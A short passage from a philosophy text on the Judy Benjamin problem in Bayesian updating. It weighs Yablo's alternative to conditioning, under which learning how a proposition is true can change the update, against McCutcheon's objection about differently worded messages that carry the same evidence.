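Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) develops an alternative to conditioning that may bear on the extreme case. Conditioning on a proposition leaves all probabilities given that proposition unchanged. Yablo argues that this is sometimes wrong, because when we learn that something is true we may also change our minds about *how* it is true. "Not in Red Second Company" could be true because Judy is in Blue or because she is in Red Headquarters. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same states might then call for different updates. This would give someone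 who wants 0.5 a principled reason to treat "if you are in Red, you are in Headquarters" differently from "you are not in Red Second Company". It would not by itself answer McCutcheon, whose two messages come from an officer with the same evidence each time, so Judy learns nothing about where she is from the difference in wording.
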